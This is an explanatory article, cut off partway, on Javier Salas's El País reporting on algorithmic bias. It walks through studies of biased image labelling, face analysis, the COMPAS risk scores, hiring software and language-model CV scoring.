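# Javier Salas's El País reporting on algorithmic bias and automated decision-making

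## Who is Javier Salas, and what has he written about algorithms?

Javier Salas is a Spanish journalist who covers science, health and technology for the newspaper El País. One subject associated with his work there is algorithmic bias, meaning errors or outcomes of a computer system that systematically disadvantage one group of people. It matters most where computers make, or largely make, decisions about people. Benítez Eyzaguirre (2019), in *Ética y transparencia para la detección de sesgos algorítmicos de género*, argued that organisations in nearly every field now rely on algorithms for decisions because they trust almost blindly that computing removes error and prejudice.

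Salas was on the founding team of the newspaper Público and worked for the website of Informativos Telecinco, a television news service, according to *Javier Salas*, an undated profile by the US Council for the Advancement of Science Writing (CASW). In 2012 he and six colleagues created Materia, an independent science news website. Two years later Materia became the science section of El País, Spain's national research council reported when it announced a prize for the team (CSIC, 2021). He has been at El País ever since. The CASW profile lists him as editor for science, health and technology in its heading but as deputy editor in its text, so his current rank is uncertain.

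His best-known article is about the coronavirus, not algorithmic bias. *A room, a bar and a classroom* (Zafra and Salas, 2020) used graphics to explain how the virus spreads through indoor air and how much different precautions help, drawing on an estimation tool by the atmospheric chemist José Luis Jiménez. By June 2021 it had reached more than 12 million readers, making it the most-read piece in El País's history. In 2021 it won Zafra and Salas an Ortega y Gasset award, a Malofiej award, and the AAAS Kavli Science Journalism gold award for science reporting at a large outlet, as listed in the Kavli Foundation's *Celebrating Science Journalists Around the World*. No Spanish journalist had won a Kavli award before them, according to CASW.

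CSIC and the BBVA Foundation gave their joint prize to all seven founders of Materia for their journalism across the sciences. The jury praised them for putting discoveries in context and pointing out the limits of the research as well as its strengths. That is a useful standard for articles about algorithms, but praise for a whole science desk is weak evidence about one reporter's work on one subject.

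### The articles on algorithms

The list of Salas's articles on this subject is short. Two El País articles are probably his, but their bylines and exact dates are unconfirmed.

- **2017:** "Si está en la cocina, es una mujer" ("If it's in the kitchen, it's a woman"). The headline matches a finding that the computer scientist Jieyu Zhao and four colleagues published that year, that image software can link women with kitchens more strongly than the photographs it learned from do.
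- **2018:** "Google arregla su algoritmo 'racista' borrando a los gorilas" ("Google fixes its 'racist' algorithm by erasing the gorillas"). The subject is Google Photos, which in 2015 had tagged pictures of Black people as gorillas; Google's remedy, according to Eticas Foundation's *Google Photos’ racist labeling*, was to stop the software from identifying gorillas at all.

Judging by their headlines, both articles are news reports. Each covers something first reported by others, a team of researchers in one case and the American magazine Wired in the other, which limits what readers can infer about Salas's own views. His choice to cover a study on sexist image labels suggests that he thought it worth readers' time, but not that he endorsed the researchers' remedies or held a position on regulation. The wording of the headlines is also poor evidence of his views, since editors often write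 them. The 2018 headline sounds somewhat sceptical because it contrasts "fixes" with "erasing", but it also puts "racist" in quotation marks.

No article by Salas on hiring software, risk scores or the use of algorithms by public administrations has been identified, though he may have written some. His colleagues at El País covered the same subjects, so there is no reason to credit him with a story about a discriminatory system just because the paper ran it.

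The Spanish press was also already covering artificial intelligence extensively when he was writing. Tajahuerce-Ángel and Franco, of the Complutense University of Madrid, collected 384 articles on robotics and artificial intelligence from the websites of El País, El Mundo and La Vanguardia between January 2017 and March 2018, a period that includes the year of the kitchen article. They wanted to know whether the coverage itself reproduced sexist stereotypes, which is a fair question because journalists, like software, can pass on stereotypes about women and technology.

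### How a program learns from examples

An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to turn data into a result, such as a label, a score or a decision. Benítez Eyzaguirre defines it more strictly, as a finite number of well-defined instructions, for a specific type of data, that leave no room for interpretation. She adds that in many problems an exact answer is out of reach, so the designer settles for one that is good enough to be useful. Aiming for a useful answer does not guarantee that it will be neutral or impartial.

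Many algorithms are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. This consistency is a much weaker property than fairness, though it can look like fairness because computers don't have moods or get tired. For example, a rule that marks down every applicant from one neighbourhood is consistent but unfair.

For a long time programmers wrote such rules themselves. According to Ortiz de Zarate (2023), conventional algorithms depended entirely on their programmers, while newer ones have more autonomy and can "learn" from experience, somewhat as people pick up what their society approves of by living in it. This is usually called machine learning, which means building a program by having it find patterns in examples, known as training data. The comparison with human learning is helpful only up to a point, because a child who draws the wrong lesson from one household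 will meet other households, while a program has only the examples that somebody collected for it.

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants software that predicts from a photograph whether a loaf is good enough to sell. The company photographs 1,000 loaves and has tasters label each one "good" or "bad", without anyone writing down what a good loaf looks like. The program starts with more or less random guesses, compares them with the labels, and adjusts its internal numbers so that its next guesses are a little closer. After many rounds, its guesses match the tasters' labels most of the time, and the company starts using it on loaves that no one has tasted.

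### How bias gets in

Ferrante (2021), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, defines a system as biased when its predictions systematically benefit one group over another, making the results unjust or unequal. The word "systematically" separates bias from the mistakes every program makes, which are only a quality problem if they affect everyone equally. "Unjust" is harder to define, because some differences in treatment have a good reason. For example, if rye loaves really did come out of the oven burnt more often, it would be reasonable for a program to reject more of them.

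In the bakery, the trouble could start with the data. If 900 of the 1,000 photographs show white loaves and only 100 show rye, the program has far fewer examples of rye to learn from. Once in use, on loaves in the same proportions, it might misjudge 5% of the white loaves and 40% of the rye, with nearly all the rye errors being good loaves rejected. That makes 45 errors on white bread and 40 on rye in every 1,000 loaves, so the company can truthfully advertise software that is right 91.5% of the time. For a baker who makes only rye, it is right 60% of the time. The figures are invented, but in any system that people judge by one overall average, the smaller a group is, the less its errors affect that average.

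The labels might also be at fault, even if the photographs are perfectly balanced. If the tasters grew up on soft factory bread, they may mark a dense, sour loaf as "bad" when there is nothing wrong with it. Data Responsibly, which uses baking to explain artificial intelligence in a comic, makes a similar point about how the popularity of Wonder Bread, an American factory loaf, can shape people's idea of how bread should taste. This bias is harder to catch than a shortage of examples. More photographs of rye would only teach the program the tasters' prejudice more exactly. Testing would not expose it either if the same tasters' verdicts were used as the right answers, because a program that copied them perfectly would score 100%.

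A program can also be given the wrong goal. The company wants to know which loaves are good, but "good" is hard to measure, so it has the program predict which loaves will sell. Rye sits on the bottom shelf and sells slowly. The program correctly predicts that rye will keep selling slowly, and the company stops baking it. The data and the predictions are accurate. The mistake was treating sales as a measure of quality, a choice a person made before the program processed any photographs.

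Using the system can make any of this worse. Data Responsibly describes a loop in which a system changes the world, and the changed world then affects how the system works later. In the bakery, fewer rye loaves on the shelves means fewer rye sales to learn from next year, so the new version of the program will predict even less demand for rye. In the comic's other example, which is more relevant to a newspaper, algorithms on social networks choose which news people see, and so shape what they know of the world.

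The evidence for these routes is uneven when the subjects are people, but the effect of the data is well documented. Benítez Eyzaguirre cites the work of Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who in 2017 measured which words machine-learning software associates with each other after processing large amounts of ordinary text. The software associated women's names and other female words more closely with home life, the arts and emotion, and male words more closely with professions and science. It had learned this pattern from the way people write, not from a rule someone had written.

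Benítez Eyzaguirre also argues that bias enters through the people who decide what problem an algorithm should solve and what counts as success. She writes that in many fields those people are Western men, whose view of the world shapes the design, sometimes without their noticing. This is plausible, and the bakery's choice of sales as its goal shows how it could happen, but she doesn't support it with a measurement comparable to the one for language. More varied teams, the remedy her argument implies, would do little about a skewed collection of photographs unless someone on the team thought to count them.

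### What opacity means

A system is opaque when the people it affects, or outsiders, cannot learn how it reaches its results. Part of this opacity is secrecy. Benítez Eyzaguirre's main example is the search engine, whose algorithm the company treats as an industrial secret. Once the user closes the page, no record of the search results remains that an outsider could check, so the company can change them later or deny what they showed.

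Secrecy about algorithms is seldom total. Google has explained the principle behind PageRank, its original method of ranking web pages. A page gains value when other pages link to it, and links from highly ranked pages count for more. Google also runs a public website about how its search works. But users cannot work out from this why one page came first on a particular day, because the ranking also depends on location, language and past searches. Somebody who has been refused something by an automated system usually wants to know why it produced that result for them, rather than how it works in general.

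Machine learning also makes a program's decisions hard to explain, even when the program isn't secret. If the bakery chain handed over its entire program, the rye baker would find a very long list of numbers, none of which stands for "rye" or "too dense". The company's own engineers might struggle to say why the program rejected a given loaf, because they didn't write the rule it used. The program arrived at that rule by adjusting the numbers to fit the examples.

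Even if the baker had a clear reason for the program's rejection of her loaf, she could not tell whether the program was biased, because she would not know how it treated the white loaves from the bakery across the street. Bias is a pattern across many cases, so somebody has to collect and compare them to detect it. Benítez Eyzaguirre, drawing on a 2017 report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, concludes that users have no way to detect such biases or to tell whether a system has classified them fairly.

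## What did he report about bias in image and face recognition?

The two articles probably written by Salas are about software that labels photographs. Whom he quoted and what he concluded are unconfirmed, but the research and events behind the headlines are well documented.

El País's Brazilian edition ran a kitchen story in its science pages on 19 September 2017, judging by a web address in a footnote to *Elas na inteligência artificial*, Wassermann's (2024) article on gender and AI. She cites it to argue, correctly, that if cooking was traditionally women's work, there are more pictures of women doing it, and software comes to recognise people in kitchens as women. The study that matches the Spanish headline also measured how much the software exaggerated the imbalance.

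### The kitchen study

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested two kinds of image software. One kind describes a scene by naming the activity and who or what plays each part in it, such as cooking, with a woman as the cook and a spatula as the tool. For this task, the researchers used photographs from imSitu, a collection of about 125,000 images. They dropped activities that have little to do with people, such as wagging, which left 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images.

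The other kind lists the objects in a picture. For this the researchers used MS-COCO, a standard collection for testing object recognition. It doesn't record whether a person is a man or a woman, so they relied on each image's five captions and threw out any image whose captions mentioned both. They kept 66 kinds of object that appeared often enough alongside people.

They measured bias for each activity by dividing the number of training photographs with a man in the main role by the number with either a man or a woman in it. A score of 0.5 means balance, 1 means only men and 0 means only women. They then calculated the same ratio from the labels that the trained software gave to new photographs. They assumed that the new photographs had about the same mix of men and women as the training ones, so accurate software should produce about the same score. If the score moves further from 0.5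 in the direction it already leaned, the software has amplified the bias.

In the cooking photographs, men were 33% of the cooks in the training data but only 16% in the software's labels, so the ratio of women to men rose from two to one to more than five to one. According to the paper's abstract, cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women in the training set, and the software raises the disparity to 68%. Those figures match the gap between women's and men's shares in percentage points (about 67 minus 33, then 84 minus 16), and don't mean that women were only a third more likely than men to be the cook.

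"If it's in the kitchen, it's a woman" is an exaggeration, since the software labelled about one cook in six as a man. A similar claim about men and "tuning" would have been closer to the truth, because men were 88% of the people shown tuning in the training photographs and 100% in the software's labels.

The typical effect was much smaller than in either example. The average shift was 5 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects, and more than half of the activities showed no amplification. The shift was larger, averaging 7.2 points, for activities in which one sex made up at least 70% of the people in the training photographs.

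Most of the bias also ran towards men, with about 65% of the activities and 87% of the objects appearing more often with men than with women. Computer keyboards and mice were already associated more with men, and training increased that bias by more than 10 points. An article that gave only the cooking figures would lead readers to overestimate the general effect.

To explain why software might exaggerate a pattern it learned rather than just copy it, Zhao and colleagues point to a simpler case, in which a program trained only to be accurate learns to give the majority answer every time. If a program sees 100 photographs of cooks with their faces hidden, and 67 of them are women, it gets 67 right by always answering "woman". Answering "woman" at random in 67% of cases would reproduce the true proportions but get only about 56 right, so training rewards the first strategy.

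Most real photographs give better clues than that, so the activity has less influence on the software's guess. But when a picture is ambiguous, the software can use the activity to make a guess about the person. The same method works well for objects, such as identifying an unclear object in a cook's hand as a spatula.

### What the correction could and could not do

The researchers changed how the program chose its final labels, without retraining it or collecting new photographs. For each activity, they required the share of men among the labels to stay within 5 percentage points of the share in the training data. For cooking, that meant between 28% and 38%.

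The rule applies to a ratio across many photographs, so the procedure labels the whole batch and finds the activities that break the rule. It then slightly lowers the score of each overused combination, such as "woman" with "cooking", and labels everything again, repeating this up to 100 times. The method, known as Lagrangian relaxation, mostly changes labels where the program had scored the alternatives almost equally. It doesn't use the correct labels for the new photographs.

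On the final test, average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects. The price was tiny. Accuracy on activities and roles went from 24.14% to 24.01%, and the score for objects from 45.40% to 45.38%. (The first pair of numbers is also a reminder of how poor this software was, with or without the correction.)

The correction left much of the problem in place. The number of activities outside the permitted range fell only from 149 to 102. The share of cooks labelled as men, for example, rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of 28%.

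The correction's deeper limit was its target, the gender ratio in the training photographs. Even if it had worked perfectly, the software would still have labelled two-thirds of cooks as women. Matching the photographs makes sense if they are a fair sample of who cooks, but these came from the web, where the mix depends partly on what people choose to photograph and upload. Matching the ratio also doesn't guarantee that each person is labelled correctly. A program could mistake ten men for women and ten women for men and still have a perfect ratio.

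Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated gender as binary and relied on annotators' perception of it, used only one measure of bias, and did not know whether other kinds of software amplify bias more or less. Image software has changed so much since 2017 that their percentages no longer describe current systems. The incentive they identified is more general, because software judged only on accuracy still scores better by guessing the majority when the evidence is weak.

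Mislabeling a photograph of a cook does little harm by itself, but Wassermann describes a case with clearer victims. It comes from a 2023 investigation by Mauro and Schellmann of the software that social networks use to screen out offensive images. The software rated pictures of women showing small areas of skin as inappropriate while letting bare-chested men through, and it gave pregnant bellies a high probability of being sexual content. A network may then show the post to fewer people without telling the woman who posted it. If she finds her customers there, she loses business to male competitors and may never learn why.

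### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, noticed that the app had begun sorting his pictures by content. It had correctly recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). It had also created a folder called "Gorillas", which contained only pictures of him and a friend, both of whom are Black. He complained on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used to get such a result.

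Yonatan Zunger, Google's chief social architect, quickly replied that this was "100% Not OK", according to *Google apologizes photos app tags two black people gorillas* (2015). In a statement to the news agency AFP, a company spokesperson apologised and promised immediate action to prevent a repeat, according to En Segundos' *Google se disculpa por confundir foto de afroamericanos con gorilas* (2015).

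Zunger also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). This is useful to an engineer because it suggests that the program had a wider problem telling people from animals, but it is a poor defence of the result. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) traces the comparison of Black people with apes to the thirteenth century and describes how people used it to justify slavery and colonialism. A white user whom the app labels as a dog faces no such history, yet a test of overall accuracy would count the two mistakes equally.

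In January 2018, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) revealed that Google's remedy had been to block the label "gorilla". Google had also blocked "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures by AI systems. The El País headline about erasing the gorillas was in line with other coverage, such as New York Magazine's *Google Removed Gorillas From Search to Fix Racist Algorithm* (2018), which made almost the same joke at Google's expense.

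The block was still in place eight years after the complaint. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported that the app still could not find gorillas in May 2023.

Blocking the label was a reasonable first step. Someone back from Rwanda who can't search for gorilla pictures loses a minor convenience, while another person mislabeled the way Alciné was would suffer a serious insult. A company that doesn't yet know why its software makes such a mistake should prevent a repeat that same day, and removing the label does so almost perfectly.

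The block is much worse as a substitute for repair, because removing a word from the list of possible answers does not make a program better at recognizing dark-skinned faces. The same weakness could show up under another label, or in another product that uses the same technology. The block also prevents outsiders from testing whether the software would still make the mistake, and users can't tell from an empty search result that Google has switched something off.

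Deleting a word works only if the product can do without it. Wassermann mentions research on self-driving cars that are worse at recognising Black pedestrians. A carmaker cannot fix that by deleting "pedestrian", because the car has to recognise pedestrians to avoid hitting them.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* describes the problem as unsolved in 2023. That may be right, but the block alone doesn't prove it. Google may have been unable to fix the software, or it may have improved it a great deal and decided that restoring the gorilla search wasn't worth the risk of even one repeat in a billion photographs. Outsiders can't tell which. It would have helped if Google had announced the block in 2015, then published tests of how often the software confused people with animals, broken down by skin colour. The correction in the kitchen study also changed labels without retraining the program,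 but its inventors published the results, including how much bias remained.

### Guessing a person's sex from a face

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of bias in face software, in February 2018, five months after the kitchen article ran in Brazil. The Google article probably followed soon after Wired's report, which would place it before the study too. No article by Salas about the study has been identified.

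Buolamwini had run into the problem herself as a student. She built a mirror that was supposed to place an inspiring image, such as a lion or the tennis player Serena Williams, over her reflection. The camera software could not find her face until she put on a white mask.

*Gender Shades* examined a different task, guessing from a photograph whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and graded each person's skin on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. They ran the photographs through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese service.

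OnCuba News' *La historia del algoritmo* gives the programs' rounded error rates as no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men and up to 35% for darker-skinned women. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. The 35% figure is for the worst of the three programs. Microsoft's program, the best on darker-skinned women, got about 21% of them wrong.

The likely cause is the limited diversity of the face collections used to build such tools. Wassermann notes that Buolamwini's earlier work had already shown this problem.

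IBM and Microsoft responded by updating their software. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped below 2% at Microsoft, to about 4% at Face++ and to about 17% at IBM. Amazon, which was not in the first study, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. So companies could reduce the gap quickly once somebody had publicly measured it, which makes the long silence about gorillas harder to excuse.

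Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is not the same as recognising who they are. It was right, but that didn't excuse its score. Many accounts of the study confuse the two, including the one in OnCuba News, which presents the figures as errors in "recognition".

### Matching a face to a name

Face recognition in the strict sense compares two photographs and estimates whether they show the same person. It can miss a true match, which might leave a traveller stuck at a passport gate. It can also falsely match two different people, which is the more dangerous error when police are searching for a suspect.

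The US standards agency NIST published a large test of this in 2019, covering 189 programs. With many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. But some of the most accurate programs had very small gaps, and several programs from Asian developers did not have the usual high rate of false matches for East Asian faces. This suggests that large gaps are not inevitable and that the choice of training photographs strongly affects them.

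Large gaps have persisted, however, in software the police use. In December 2025 the British government released tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the program officers used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory measured how often a search returned somebody when the person in the photograph was not in the database. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

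In 1,000 such searches, that comes to about 99 false leads for Black women and fewer than one for white people. A stricter setting reduces false leads but also makes the program miss more of the people police are looking for. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent testing.

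## What evidence is there that hiring tools and risk scores discriminate?

A score that predicts behaviour is harder to check than a face match. Police can often discover a wrong match by checking where the person was, but acting on a score can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. A defendant jailed until trial can't show that he would have stayed out of trouble, and an applicant who never gets an interview can't show that she would have done the job well.

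Neither of the two articles that Salas probably wrote deals with risk scores, but his El País colleagues covered flawed algorithms. Domínguez (2018) described how design mistakes in them affect millions of people, and Pascual (2021), in *RisCanvi*, reported on the reoffending score that Catalan prisons use. Elsewhere in the Spanish press, Francescutti (2018), in *Algoritmos para la manipulación política y la discriminación*, reviewed a book by the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil. She argues that some US reoffending scores take into account where people live and whether their friends have criminal records, which leads to harsher sentences for people from poor neighbourhoods.

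A score can also be inaccurate without discriminating. Francescutti opens with the example of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington who lost her job in 2011 after an algorithm rated her poorly. Parents and her headteacher thought well of her, and the rating was based on a few dozen tests from a single school year. Her case is good evidence that the algorithm measured teaching poorly, but not that it was biased, because only a comparison between groups can show bias. Reporters made such a comparison for a program called COMPAS.

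### The COMPAS figures

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used it to help decide bail and sentences, according to Third Bit's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2026). In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an analysis of the county's scores.

The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept those scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they counted people as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated any score of 5 or more as a flag because the maker's guide says supervising agencies pay more attention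 to medium and high scores.

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it had given a low score to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, meaning people who were flagged but did not reoffend.

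Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, criticised the method and defended the test's accuracy in a letter to ProPublica. Its main argument was that a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and sees only a score, which should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did fairly well on that measure, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants it flagged went on to reoffend.

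### Why both can be true

Suppose a score is used on two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 60 people will reoffend, and in group B, 30 will. The score flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 42 | 21 |
| Everyone flagged | 70 | 35 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 28 of 40 (70%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

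A flagged person has a 60% risk of reoffending in both groups, as Northpointe would want. Yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is three and a half times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. This happens without anyone deliberately skewing the score. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score has to flag more people there, and because 40% of the flags are wrong in both groups, group A ends up with more wrong flags. Group A also has fewer non-reoffenders, so each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

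The relationship can be written as a formula. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who get a flag is then

*c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, only the last part can differ. It is 1.5 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, which accounts for the whole gap. Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). The gap disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score produces no false positives.

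The example is more extreme than the real case. In group A, the flag doesn't help predict who will reoffend, because 18 of the 30 people without one also reoffend, the same 60% rate as those with one. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, a smaller difference than in the example, and COMPAS scores had some predictive value for both groups. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (72% against 52%), which further widened the gap in false positives.

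A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but it would then be treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which would be hard to defend in a US court. So the dispute is partly about values. Northpointe's measure helps a judge decide how much weight to give a score, while ProPublica's shows whom the mistakes harm. Those mistakes matter a great deal before trial, when a person in jail can lose a job or a home without a conviction.

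### What the COMPAS data can't settle

ProPublica also tried to test whether COMPAS would score two people with the same record differently, which the unequal error rates don't show. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

This is weaker evidence than the error rates because the analysis sorted people into three age brackets (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. It treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. If the Black defendants within a bracket were younger on average, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race. Researchers could check this directly if they had the program, but the company keeps it secret.

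ProPublica published its data, which allowed others to check its work. *Predicting Crime*, an online statistics lesson, shows students how to rebuild the table of errors from the original file of 7,214 people. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off correctly to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did. The file therefore contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate to 45% from about 36%.

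The mistake affected the numbers that support Northpointe's side of the argument more than it affected ProPublica's main finding. The reporters calculated the false positive rate only among people who did not reoffend, so it left out the extra reoffenders. Northpointe's side relies on the 63% and 59% figures, which included them and were therefore too high.

A bigger difficulty is that both sides counted arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, a score could predict arrests equally well for both and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Reanalyzing the Broward data cannot rule this out. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised the same possibility in 2013 about another widely used score, after noticing that racial gaps appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada.

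COMPAS also failed Northpointe's own test when women were compared with men. Among people with high scores, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, so the same score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. This disparity got far less attention than the results on race, though López Zamora's *La mujer en la inteligencia artificial* lists COMPAS among the algorithms that perpetuate gender gaps.

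The evidence is less clear for Hispanic defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) reported evidence that pretrial scores had a disparate impact on them, meaning that a tool disadvantages one group whether or not anyone intended it. But in ProPublica's adjusted analysis, Hispanic defendants were less likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. Results for other scores also vary. A 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme found that one score wrongly rated 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of white men. A 2016 study of 34,000 federal offenders found higher average scores for Black people but concluded that bias was not the reason.

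### Hiring tools

Researchers know much less about hiring software in actual use, because employers rarely publish who applied and whom the software rejected. According to Francescutti, O'Neil argues that filters for low-paid jobs are meant to exclude as many people as possible cheaply rather than find the best worker. If so, employers have little reason to check whether the software rejected good applicants.

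The most famous case is Amazon's. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had started building programs in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The programs learned from ten years of applicants' CVs, most of them from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers removed the effect of those words but could not be sure that the programs would not sort men from women in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

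Dastin's story about Amazon's hiring tool shows how a program can learn from past hiring to favor men, but not how much harm the tool did, if any. Dastin relied on anonymous sources who knew the project, and Amazon released no error rates. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess a CV. Researchers can test such models for bias by changing only the applicant's name. Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues did this in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). They had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the names at random, so differences in qualifications could not explain a consistent gap between groups.

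The models tended to give women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills. They gave Black men lower scores than similar white men. If an employer interviewed everyone above a given score, the differences would change an applicant's chances by about 1 to 3 percentage points. The penalty fell on Black men but not on Black women, so an average for all women or all Black applicants would have hidden part of the pattern.

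David Rozado found a similar preference for women in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025). He gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 30,800 decisions in 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. An applicant could reasonably find this more alarming than the preference for women, because it means much of the choice had nothing to do with either CV's content.

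Both experiments found a gender bias opposite to that of Amazon's tool, so it is too simple to say that hiring algorithms discriminate against women. Neither experiment followed real applicants, and both tested models that companies have since replaced, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models. An employer could still apply the same method to its own software before using it on anyone.

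### Are people any better?

People are biased too, so replacing an unfair program with a person may not help. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made the best-known comparison between COMPAS and human judgment. They gave online volunteers short descriptions of Broward defendants, including age, sex and criminal history, and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. The volunteers were right 63% of the time individually and 67% when the researchers pooled their answers, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%.

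The volunteers' errors were also unequal. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of white defendants, without being told anyone's race. COMPAS's figures for the same sample were 40% and 25%. Hiding race did not remove the gap, probably because criminal records differ by race, partly because of how police and courts have treated people in the past.

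Other researchers objected that the volunteers learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. When Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment without this feedback in 2020, people did worse than the algorithms. Dressel replied, according to Scientific American, that online volunteers may know nothing about criminal justice, unlike the people who make these predictions for a living. This point is fair, but it applies equally to the original study, which can't show how COMPAS compares with an experienced judge.

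In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jure Leskovec and colleagues used bail decisions from New York City to estimate how a program would have performed. They found that it could have cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42%, while also reducing racial disparities, without any increase in pretrial offending, which in their data chiefly meant failing to appear in court. This is the best argument for risk scores, and a serious one, but it comes from a simulation in which the program's ranking determines who is released. In most courts, a judge sees the score and then decides.

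A 2011 Kentucky law made judges consult a risk score. Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores, a disparity that even an unbiased score would not have prevented.

The closest human comparison for hiring is an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large American employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by about 2 percentage points. An and colleagues estimated gaps of similar size for language models, though they measured whether a score was above a cut-off, not whether an employer replied.

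Human recruiters and a shared hiring model can discriminate equally on average but affect applicants differently. Kline and colleagues found that a minority of companies accounted for much of the discrimination, so an applicant whom one employer treated unfairly had a decent chance of fair treatment from the next. If many employers use the same model, the same applicants may lose out at all of them.

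Keeping a person in charge of the final choice may do little to prevent discrimination. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), with 528 people who chose among equally qualified candidates. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they favoured that race too, in up to 90% of cases.

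## Would opening the algorithms make them accountable?

If people tend to follow a program's advice, putting a person in charge is not enough, and outsiders need a way to check the program. Campaigners usually ask for transparency, meaning that people can learn how a system works. Accountability is more demanding, because somebody has to answer for the system's mistakes and correct them.

Salas is not known to have argued for either in an article. The closest is an article, probably his, about Google blocking photo labels, a fix the company had not announced. His views on transparency are therefore unknown, as are those of anyone he quoted about it. Others made the case in Spain.

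In La Marea's *Hasta qué punto necesitamos o queremos usar algoritmos para cambiar el mundo* (2021), an interviewee named Padilla compares automated refusals with court judgments. If a judge in a rape case brings up the woman's miniskirt, others can attack the reasoning, and the argument may change how courts think. Someone who is refused a mortgage without being told why has no reasoning to challenge.

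This is a good argument for giving reasons, but it doesn't show that anyone should publish code. People often use "opening the algorithm" to mean both, as well as disclosing that a system exists and letting outsiders test it.

### Four kinds of openness

The most modest demand is to tell people that a system is in use. Without such a notice, the rye baker from the earlier example wouldn't know that software had rejected her loaf, so she wouldn't know whom to ask. But she couldn't learn from the notice whether the software works.

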